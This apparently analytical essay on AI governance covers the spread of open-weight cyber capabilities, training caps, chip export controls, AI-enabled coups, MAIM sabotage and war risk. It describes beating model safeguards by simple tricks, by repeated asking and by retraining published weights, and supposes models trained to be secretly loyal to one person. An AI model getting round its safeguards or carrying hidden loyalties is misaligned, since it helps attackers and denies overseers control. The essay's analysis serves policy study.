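In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. The company did not release it to the public, but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), explains that the company expected other developers to catch up and wanted defenders to have a head start.

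The head start lasted about five months. By September anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had strong abilities of the same kind. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in this comparison, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

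The restriction delayed the spread of the ability but did not prevent it, which is roughly what one would expect from Toner's argument. It was also one company's decision and did not bind Zhipu. A treaty could bind both companies, but it would need to allow for bad forecasts. In July, when the Chinese company Moonshot announced its model Kimi K3, Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected China to match Anthropic's Fable, a general-use model built on the later Mythos 5, until early 2027.

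Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than its general ability suggested. In joint tests by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

Moonshot took more care with the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published on 4 November. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

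| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also kept its score below that of DeepSeek's model, which the uncut version would have beaten. In that sense Moonshot achieved its aim. However, the released model kept about five sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. Hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, and K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. A developer probably cannot remove much more of the hacking ability without making the model worse at the work people want it for. A criminal who finds K3.1 Pro inadequate can also download DeepSeek's model, so restraint by one company achieves little unless its competitors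 do the same.

### The lag of open-weight models

How much time a restricted release gains depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a broad index of abilities. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a similar method with its own index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, estimate the gap in hacking alone.

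| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka | General ability, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
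| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so on its tests the time available to defenders has shrunk. The simulated networks in those tests have no active defenders, which makes them easier to attack than a well-run bank's network. AISI also warns against extending its results to other abilities, and there seems to be no comparable figure for biology, where the size of the gap matters most.

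Some models with public weights are too large to run at home. Kimi K3 has nearly three trillion parameters, which at four bits each fill about 1.5 terabytes. That is the memory of roughly 19 H100 chips, slightly above the 16-chip limit in the MIRI agreement. Chip tracking might therefore make it hard for a terrorist group to run such a model on its own machines, at least until somebody produces a smaller one that is just as good.

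But the group could rent the chips. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a long attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, records of who owns a chip matter less than whether cloud companies know who is using it and what for.

### What alignment changes

Misuse is harder when a company hosts its model and has aligned it well. The model refuses to help with a pathogen, and if someone gets around the refusal, the company can fix the weakness and ban the user. These safeguards don't depend on the size of the training run, so a larger model that refuses reliably may be safer than a small one that doesn't.

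Once the weights are public, the developer loses these options, and anyone with a copy can retrain the model to stop refusing. AISI's testers did not need to retrain DeepSeek V4-Pro, because when it occasionally refused a hacking task, they could get past the refusal by asking again a few times.

Moonshot's method may be harder to undo, since prompts cannot extract something a model never learned. But a well-equipped group could train the model on the missing material.

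Whether alignment reduces misuse therefore depends on whose wishes the model follows. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques, and likely improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A method for making AI pursue chosen goals can work no matter who chooses them. An unreliable model is less useful for an attack, because it may misinterpret the plan or drift off the task halfway through. Better alignment removes these faults for terrorists who have the model's weights as well as for legitimate users such as hospitals.

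Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think this trade-off is inevitable. A developer could in principle align a model without making it more useful to malicious users, for instance by giving it firm ethical limits that no user can override. Those limits would have to survive retraining by someone determined to remove them, which is much harder to engineer than getting a hosted chatbot to refuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also recommend making models more robust against manipulation, limiting what AI systems can do, and above all good governance.

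Optimists about alignment have more reason than pessimists to worry about who has a model's weights. If developers can soon make AI do exactly what its operator wants, as optimists expect, a model with published weights will also follow the instructions of a terrorist who runs it.

### What a cap would add

A terrorist group can get access to a dangerous model by using a hosted service, downloading published weights, stealing secret ones or training its own. Measures short of a cap can address each route. Safeguards and identity checks apply to hosted services, release rules to published weights, better security to theft, and chip tracking to training. None of these would stop every attempt. A cap has one advantage over them, because a model that was never trained can't be stolen or published.

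For hacking, this advantage comes late, because people already have copies of GLM-5.3 and the MIRI agreement would let them keep using it. A cap could stop people from getting copies of more capable successors for a while, but so could a rule against publishing the weights, and that rule would still let companies offer the same models to customers they have screened.

A cap might also give defenders less warning. The leading companies can currently outspend most developers of open models, so defenders usually see an ability in a closed model some months before criminals can download it. Under a strict cap, the leading companies could not use their larger budgets for larger training runs, and open-weight developers would probably catch up. Dangerous abilities would then arrive later but spread faster. A rule that delays only the release of weights would give defenders more warning, because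 companies could keep developing closed models while everyone else waited longer for the same abilities.

A supporter of the cap could reply that the extra months are worthless if defenders cannot use them. If engineered pathogens will always beat vaccines, and weights always leak eventually, the world is safe only if nobody builds the model. This is a serious possibility for the worst pathogens. But staying safe would then require keeping a fixed ability out of reach permanently, which faces the uranium problem, so the cap would also need research restrictions like MIRI's. Some people may think those restrictions are justified to prevent a pandemic. They should then argue for both the cap and the restrictions, since a cap at 10^24 FLOP alone would only postpone the problem.

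Toner does not promise that the alternative will work either. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Such a technique would do as much damage under a cap, since limiting new training runs does not remove old models from people's computers.

### A treaty against misuse

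American and Chinese experts have already discussed what their governments could do together. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, and several of its members contributed to a collection on terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. Chan's opening essay, *AI risks from non-state actors*, proposes common safety guidelines for AI models, including limits on help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks. Without common guidelines, criminals in either country could use whichever country's models had weaker safeguards.

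Chan would also have the two governments share information about people who try to misuse AI, including examples of their requests, and set up emergency lines of communication. A group might attack one country and frame the other, and officials would need a quick way to clear this up.

None of this limits how powerful either country's AI may become. Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese contributors, says the aim should be to keep the most dangerous abilities away from non-state actors without trying to constrain either country's AI development, and that governments should avoid "comprehensive technology denial regimes". Zheng would have the two powers agree on red lines first and then take them to the United Nations, because criminals can operate from whichever country has the weakest rules.

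The main gap in these proposals is that they don't deal with open weights. Common guidelines on what models will help with would achieve little if users can download the models and retrain them. Several of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese. Zheng's stated aim seems to require some restriction on releases, but another Chinese contributor, Qi Haotian, warns against broad limits on the spread of AI, partly because they could widen the technological gap between rich and poor countries.

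A narrow rule could meet much of that concern. Mozilla's examples of useful open AI include speech recognition for the Māori language and a phone app that diagnoses diseased cassava plants. A ban on releasing models with expert-level virology skills would not affect either. For the same reason, a rule based on ability is better suited to preventing misuse than a cap on computing power. A rule on release also avoids the need to predict abilities before training, because testers can examine the finished model. They would also have to try retraining it, since its users will do the same.

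Hacking is the hard case because the same skills help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks such defences could stop millions of other attacks. A critic, Papadatos, answers that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. On present evidence, a ban on releasing models with biological expertise is much easier to justify than a ban on releasing models that are good at programming.

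American policy has so far gone the other way. Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. The White House runs a voluntary review of the cyber risks of some closed frontier models, but The Next Web reports that it does not yet cover open ones. The review is therefore limited to models whose developers can still correct a mistake after release.

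Screening orders for synthetic DNA would help prevent attacks whichever AI model a terrorist used. Companies that make DNA to order can check the requested sequence against known pathogens and find out who the customer is. In the formula above, this lowers the success rate of each attempt and leaves the number of people with access unchanged. Screening needs to be international, because a customer turned away by one supplier can try another abroad. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor to the Brookings collection, supports screening but doubts that such measures will be enough. Biological laboratories are small and easy to hide, and governments have never agreed on a way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

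Finally, a treaty could require developers to wait before publishing weights above an agreed level of ability. Toner supports modest delays because they extend what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. If open models trail the leading models by about six months on hacking, an extra year would triple the time defenders have. Only a few organisations can train such models, so inspectors would have few to watch for the next few years. The rule would get harder to enforce as training became cheaper, which is a good reason to make it temporary.

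China would have some reason to see this as a trap. Its companies publish the strongest open models, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to closed ones, so a waiting period would hurt China more. China might reasonably ask that its banks and power companies get the same early access to American models that Project Glasswing gave its members.

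## Whether fear of domination supports caps, export controls or shared access

An American official who worries only about terrorists could fairly easily agree to give Chinese banks early access to a model, since it would help them defend themselves against terrorists. An official who worries about China itself would hesitate, because the same model might help the Chinese armed forces.

Fear of domination also takes several forms. A government may fear one particular rival. A smaller country may fear whichever state pulls ahead, including an ally. People in the leading country may fear that their own president, or the head of an AI company, will use obedient AI to seize power. These groups often use the same words but want different policies, and a policy that reassures one group can alarm another.

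### Staying ahead of a rival

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for keeping a lead in a June 2024 series of essays, including one titled "The free world must prevail". He expected superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and wanted the United States and its allies to be well ahead of China when it arrived. A comfortable lead would also let them slow down at the critical moment to make their systems safe, which is hard with a rival a few months behind.

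Rendall and colleagues object that at most one country can win a race, and it may not be the United States. Some analysts also expect spies to make any lead short-lived. China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so a public American effort to win could provoke the competition that Americans fear losing.

Fear of a rival supports different policies depending on which country is ahead. Someone who wants a lead has little use for a cap that binds both sides, and the MIRI team lists the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of its agreement. But a Chinese official who expects American companies to reach superintelligence first should welcome a cap, because it stops them from pulling further ahead.

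Export controls are the natural tool for the country in the lead. Since October 2022, American exporters have needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which lets Washington control chips from Taiwan.

Toner, whose research centre studied the chip supply chain in 2019, distinguishes export controls on chips from controls on the machines that make them. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, she suggested asking what the other country will do if you refuse to sell. Refusing to sell it light bulbs is pointless, because plenty of others make them. But only ASML makes the most advanced chip-making machines, so withholding them can slow China's efforts to make its own chips and keep it dependent on American ones. Toner considers the case for withholding the machines solid, though she thinks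 officials have not applied the controls very rigorously. She finds the case for withholding the chips more complicated.

American policymakers have never agreed on what the chip controls are for. According to Toner, officials first talked about Chinese weapons and human rights abuses. But drones use small chips, and face recognition does not require an enormous data centre, so controlling data-centre chips was an odd way to prevent either. Officials then said they wanted to stop China from building very advanced AI, a goal that better fits the controls. By 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was defining victory as a larger share of the chip market. Selling chips to China serves that goal but works against stopping China from building very advanced AI.

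US export policy has shifted accordingly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and some model weights, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the system. In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). That payment would do little to offset the danger if the chips helped China overpower the United States.

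The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad that they could not import. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives a threshold equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

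At half speed, 760 H100s would reach the MIRI cap of 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks, but would need more than four years to reach 10^26. The rule therefore makes it hard to rent a cluster for the largest training runs but does not restrict smaller jobs. This suits a government worried about a rival's best AI. The rule would do very little against terrorists, who need far fewer chips and usually have no registered headquarters.

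Even this rule came from a divided government. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls, but BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Hindustan Times reported in *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) that the administration was still divided over chip sales abroad. Smuggling is another problem. Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, reported suspicions that a Singapore-based company, Megaspeed, had diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China.

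Export controls may also become less effective over time. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Chinese experts argued that American pressure could speed up China's move to its own chips. Global Times is a state newspaper with an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable, since a country that cannot rely on a supplier will look for another. Toner is less sure that the controls did much to speed up this move, because Beijing had assumed since at least 2015 that it would have to make its own chips.

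### When any leader is a threat

If the controls work and the United States builds up a long lead, someone in Brazil who fears domination by any state, including the United States, is worse off. The November rule is a small example. To stop smuggling, it added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempted qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. A qualifying American company can therefore fill a data centre in São Paulo with these chips more easily than a Brazilian company can.

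Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Hadshar, describes how far an American lead, or anyone else's, might go. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. If developers can align such a system, somebody has to decide whom it obeys, and the obvious choice is the governing board of the project that built it. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other armies without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up, which would make it a world government that nobody voted for. MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative. It requires progress that is very fast, long-lasting and concentrated in one project, and they think nobody can yet rule that out.

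A cap on training that binds every state would prevent any of them from building a decisive system as long as it held, but states with equal models could still be very unequal in power.

Two hypothetical states accept the MIRI cap. State A has 500,000 H100s and State B has 100,000. At half speed, each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, so State A could in principle train a model up to the cap in 33 minutes and State B in under three hours. The two models would be equally good. Both states could then use their chips to run copies for the rest of the year. If each copy needs ten chips, State A could have 50,000 copies working around the clock and State B 10,000.

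Tightening the cap would not help State B. If *K* is the number of operations a state's chips can perform in a year and *T* is the size of one training run at the cap, then *K* − *T* is left for running copies. State A's advantage over the year is therefore

(*K*_A − *T*) / (*K*_B − *T*).

This is never lower than the ratio of chips, and it rises as the cap loosens, because training takes up a larger share of the smaller fleet than of the larger one.

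| Training cap | Training time, State A | Training time, State B | State A's advantage in copies over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 33 minutes | 2.8 hours | 5.0 times |
| 10^27 FLOP | 23 days | 116 days | 6.9 times |

Five times as many workers will not achieve five times as much, since projects also run short of materials, factories and good ideas. Equal models also remove the most frightening possibility, that one side has a system whose plans the other cannot understand. So the cap reduces the danger, but State A can still put far more copies to work on weapons, hacking or better algorithms. Better algorithms might then let it build a stronger model under the same cap.

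To remove the advantage, a treaty would have to limit each state's total computing power or redistribute the chips. In this example, State A would have to hand over 200,000 chips, which an American president seems very unlikely to propose.

### What a leader could share

Treaty proposals have included milder forms of access-sharing for years. Miotti's proposed 2023 treaty would oblige members to collaborate in good faith on distributing the benefits of safe AI worldwide, which would require little of them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop advanced models and distribute them. This was partly to give states a legitimate way to obtain powerful AI, in the hope that competition between them would become less dangerous.

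Sharing can also be part of a bargain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) draws a comparison with the Nagoya Protocol, under which countries that provide genetic resources receive some of the benefits. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that AI resources could attract countries far from the frontier into a treaty. But a country with no AI industry has little to offer in return, because it gives up almost nothing by promising not to build superintelligence. The Netherlands has more to bargain with because it could withhold its chipmaking machines, as does China because it could race to build superintelligence.

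A chip deal can go ahead without any agreement on restraint. Toner discussed a reported plan to supply the United Arab Emirates with hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips. Companies argued that China would otherwise make the same sale, though she doubts that China could produce the chips. The deal would spread computing power among more states, but it would also strengthen a hereditary ruling family that bans political parties and puts dissidents on trial.

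A recipient that fears domination should ask whether the leader could take back the benefit after building superintelligence, when the leader would no longer need anyone's goodwill. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Benefit | Could the leader withdraw it? | Added risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Yes, by not paying | Very low |
| Use of models hosted by the leader | Yes, by closing accounts | Low, with good screening |
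| Votes in a joint project | Yes, unless physical controls back them | Low |
| Chips | Only with a remote off switch | Moderate |
| Model weights | No | High |

The dominance and misuse rationales conflict most directly over the benefits that are hardest to take back, because those are also the most useful to terrorists.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes two ways for allies to share a model they have jointly funded. Users could access it over the internet, or the project could transfer a copy to a licensed organisation in each country. Internet access is safer against theft, but transferring copies would leave each ally with a working model if the partnership collapsed.

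### An international AGI project

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes sharing control of a model without giving every country a copy. He bases his design on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would found the project with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries the chip industry depends on, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members could not train models above 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval. Countries outside the project that respect the limit would receive a share of the profits, cheap access to some models and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that ignore it would lose all AI-related trade.

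Votes are proportional to shares. The United States gets 52%, the other eight founders get 15% between them, countries in good standing get 10%, and the remaining 23% is for sale. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as whom the AI obeys or when to release weights, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. To pass one, the United States would need at least five of its eight partners, and any four founders could block it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents this limited foreign influence as an advantage because it makes the plan more acceptable to Washington and less bureaucratic.

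A vote would do little to restrain a country that controls the data centres, so MacAskill adds physical safeguards. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding state could shut the data centres down. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require the consent of six founders.

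Dividing the weights would also reduce the risk of theft. As an invented example, suppose each of the nine founders independently has a 5% chance of having what it holds stolen. If each held a full copy, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.95^9, or 37%. If thieves needed six of the nine parts, their chance of getting enough would be about one in a million. The true risk would be much higher, because the project has to decrypt the weights somewhere to run the model, and a spy could steal them there. MacAskill concedes that involving more countries could make secrets harder to keep.

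One bloc could also use the off switches against another. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a bloc that designs the controls for another bloc's chips might leave a flaw that lets it restrict them later. One remedy is to fit each device with a security processor from each bloc and lock the device if the processors' outputs disagree. This would add to the cost, but states that distrust each other might insist on it.

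MacAskill's project has almost the opposite purpose to the MIRI agreement. It would limit training outside the project but fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner and thinks the extra control is worth it. An optimist about alignment can agree with him, but a pessimist would expect the nine governments in the project to bring about disaster sooner.

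It also does much more for Germany than for China. MacAskill assumes that Washington would refuse to have China as a founder, though China could join later. The founders have 67% of the votes but less than a tenth of the world's population. MacAskill and Hadshar defend a narrow coalition of democracies by arguing that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens increases the number of people represented by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. This is a good argument against dictatorship, but it is unlikely to reassure people in countries outside the coalition, such as India.

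### Seizing power at home

Sharing power among governments does not by itself protect people from their own government. Coups have always needed accomplices, because generals need soldiers and presidents need officials who will follow illegal orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, explains how AI could remove this check.

Governments might openly build AI that is loyal to a leader. For example, an army in a hurry could buy robots that obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when they conflict. Or a chief executive who has replaced most engineers with AI could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass on that loyalty until the army buys one of the systems. A few people might also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons and plan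 a takeover. A few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when the rest of the army stayed out of it, so a plotter would not need to automate every unit.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar stress that this risk exists whether or not developers solve alignment. They want developers to audit models for secret loyalties, train them to refuse to help with coups and give several independent groups access to the best systems. They also want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person commands enough of it to seize power. Their main recommendations do not include a cap on training, and a country can carry out most of them through its own laws and contracts.

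These plots require AI well beyond the systems of 2025, so a cap that kept AI below that level would still help. But a president could use the permitted models for surveillance and propaganda, and would be well placed to demand an exemption for the army.

Pursuing a lead over a rival country makes a coup easier. A government that wants to stay ahead and keep out the rival's spies may merge the leading companies into one secret project. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise against this centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If one project is far ahead, outsiders may not have good enough tools to detect hidden loyalties in its AI systems. Whoever seized power in the leading country might then dominate other countries, so Americans who want a lead over China have a strong interest in who would control that lead.

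MacAskill's plan also creates a single project, but with several governments watching it. If one government became authoritarian, the others could object and, if the off switches worked, use them. This would protect better than a purely American project. It is less clear whether it would protect better than several well-regulated companies, and MacAskill names the concentration of power among his main hesitations.

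Spreading AI more widely carries a risk here too. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that as hacking ability spreads, fewer people are needed to disrupt a country at an opportune moment, though being able to switch off a power grid doesn't necessarily let someone govern a country. This risk is a reason to share the strongest systems with courts, legislatures and competing companies before sharing them with everybody.

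### Whether the treaty would concentrate power

A strict treaty would give governments a register of every large group of chips, a say in who may train which AI systems, and files on the leading researchers. MIRI's own *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that centralised control of computing power poses a major risk of authoritarian control.

In reply, MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the number of people who would control superintelligence at one to ten, assuming that a private company builds it with little public oversight. The agreement would give societies time to set up better institutions before superintelligence is built. The paper adds that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some research, and that narrow powers, transparency and multilateral control would limit abuse.

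The figure is a guess. MacAskill and Hadshar expect a government to step in before a company becomes that powerful, since governments have armies and can monitor companies. But this might only move control from ten executives to one president, so the claim that very few people would hold control is more convincing than the number.

MIRI could draw a better argument from the coup research than the one it uses. A dictator who captured an inspectorate, however intrusive, would still depend on staff who can resign, leak documents or refuse an order, whereas a dictator with aligned superintelligence would not depend on anyone. Power over a register of chips is dangerous, but citizens have some experience of resisting that kind of power.

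However, the agreement would gather each country's chips into a small number of known buildings, which would make them easier to inspect but also easier to seize. The MIRI team acknowledges the concern that a country that broke the agreement might be able to build superintelligence quickly, because the chips would still exist. A new dictator could do the same. Foreign inspectors, who would not answer to him, would probably notice, but they could only raise the alarm.

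The veto on the treaty's council gives the United States and China some security against each other, but it would not protect other countries if the two agreed on something at the others' expense.

The MIRI team also compares its treaty with an unregulated race. The fairer comparison is with the audits, multiple suppliers and limits on military command that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend. These safeguards are much less burdensome than a halt and don't require monitoring researchers, but the three authors admit that a powerful leader could remove many of them while seizing power. If superintelligence is a year or two away and none of these safeguards exists, MIRI's reply is strong, and even an optimist might want a short halt while legislators put them in place. With more time, a country could adopt the safeguards first and would then have much less reason to give governments decades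 of control over chips and research.

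## Whether fear of war supports limits on development

Safeguards against a coup would do little to reassure a foreign rival. An American AI system that fully obeyed the Constitution could still help the armed forces hunt for Chinese submarines, and Chinese leaders might attack to prevent this.

### How obedient AI could lead to war

A preventive attack is one that a state launches because it expects to be weaker later. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war for this reason before, and think the temptation would be especially strong if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. A modest lead could then become a huge one. If one country is six months ahead when AI speeds up its research tenfold, then by the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would previously have taken five years. The follower's best chance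 to act is before the speed-up begins, and export controls may add to the pressure by convincing it that it will never catch up.

Governments would also find it hard to tell who was ahead. They can count planes and missiles, but they can't measure the abilities of a model that a rival keeps secret. Rendall and colleagues warn that two countries might go to war because each thinks it has a good chance of winning. For example, one may not know that the other's hackers are already inside its military networks.

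AI could also leave leaders less time to think. Miles Brundage describes a "flash war" in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the American research organisation RAND. In a flash war, named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, automated forces on both sides react to each other so quickly that they do serious damage before anyone can use a hotline. This could happen even if every AI system followed its orders exactly.

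The same danger could extend to nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to automate part of the decision to launch, and Rendall and colleagues think such automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind.

Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst who contributed to the same collection, is less worried about accidents. He thinks there is strong historical evidence that leaders start wars by choice. AI could cause a war only if it gave them a motive and they decided that fighting was worth the risk. Their beliefs about AI matter more than its actual capabilities.

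### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

Much of the fear of falling behind in AI comes from the possibility that AI could make the nuclear weapons of a country that is behind useless. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

The political scientist James Fearon argues in the RAND collection that this is unlikely even with superintelligence. He notes that North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Economic growth from AI would therefore not allow one nuclear power to conquer another. The attacker would need to destroy almost all of its enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or stop almost all of them from reaching their targets.

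A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions. As an invented example, if an attack has 1,000 independent steps and each works 99.9% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 37% of the time. Better AI could improve each step, but the attacker would still be relying on estimates it had never tested.

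Fearon also thinks the defender has many ways to respond. It could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or choose routes of attack by tossing a coin. No amount of intelligence can predict the result of a toss without information about it. Submarines could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of the forces that hunt them at sea. If missile defences became nearly perfect, a country could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's territory, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

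This is a strong argument against expecting an easy victory, but some of the remedies are alarming. Hiding bombs in foreign cities might preserve deterrence but also create new risks of theft, accidents and panic. Fearon acknowledges that if AI weakens existing deterrents, trying to restore them could lead to a costly and dangerous arms race. He also concedes that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, a conflict that would not directly threaten the survival of China or the United States.

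Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack. That seems right, but the case for a treaty limiting AI is then strongest if leaders cannot be confident that Fearon is right. If they accept his reasoning, they have less to gain from racing and less reason to attack a rival that is ahead. They could put more effort into protecting their nuclear forces and would have less need to limit AI.

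### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues think states can deter a rival from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage its project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The sabotage could start with spies quietly corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often, so that the finished model is disappointing. Training is unpredictable anyway, which would help them avoid suspicion. If that failed, a rival could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, first with malware and then with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a government could prevent sabotage by putting its data centres deep underground. Construction could take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers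 could still get in.

They argue that this kind of deterrence already exists and does not require long treaty negotiations. To make it safer, they propose that governments explain in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that no one bombs a data centre that only runs chatbots.

The main worry, which the MIRI team shares, is that sabotage could cause the war it is meant to prevent. Mueller warns that preventive attacks between the United States and China could escalate to a major war. A government that expected sabotage would also have reason to hide its projects, spread them among allies and threaten to retaliate against targets unrelated to AI. Rivals would then know less about its progress and have to consider more drastic attacks.

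RAND researchers have suggested ways to reduce this danger. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assessed the MAIM proposal, and Mueller and Mazarr have since worked on alternatives. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making AI companies and infrastructure more resilient, so that attacking them achieves less. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which works only if each side's most dangerous projects remain vulnerable.

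Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's programme. They cite, among others, David Abecassis of MIRI, who identified changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

MAIM also assumes that the follower is frightened enough to act. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which collects arguments about deterring superintelligence projects, starts with the premise that China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States builds superintelligence. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might instead let American companies do the expensive work, steal the results and expect to put them to better use. In that case the threat of Chinese sabotage would be weak. This argument for a treaty would also be weak, because China would have little reason to start a war.

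A treaty could still include the threat of force, as the MIRI agreement does. Brundage considers the difference between punishing a breach of agreed standards and attacking when no standards exist critical. With agreed standards, a government at least knows what it must avoid doing, whereas under MAIM each side decides for itself when the other has gone too far. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and think it would encourage states to accept verification. Sabotage might therefore help bring about a treaty, but it looks like a poor permanent substitute for one.

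### Why a race might defeat itself

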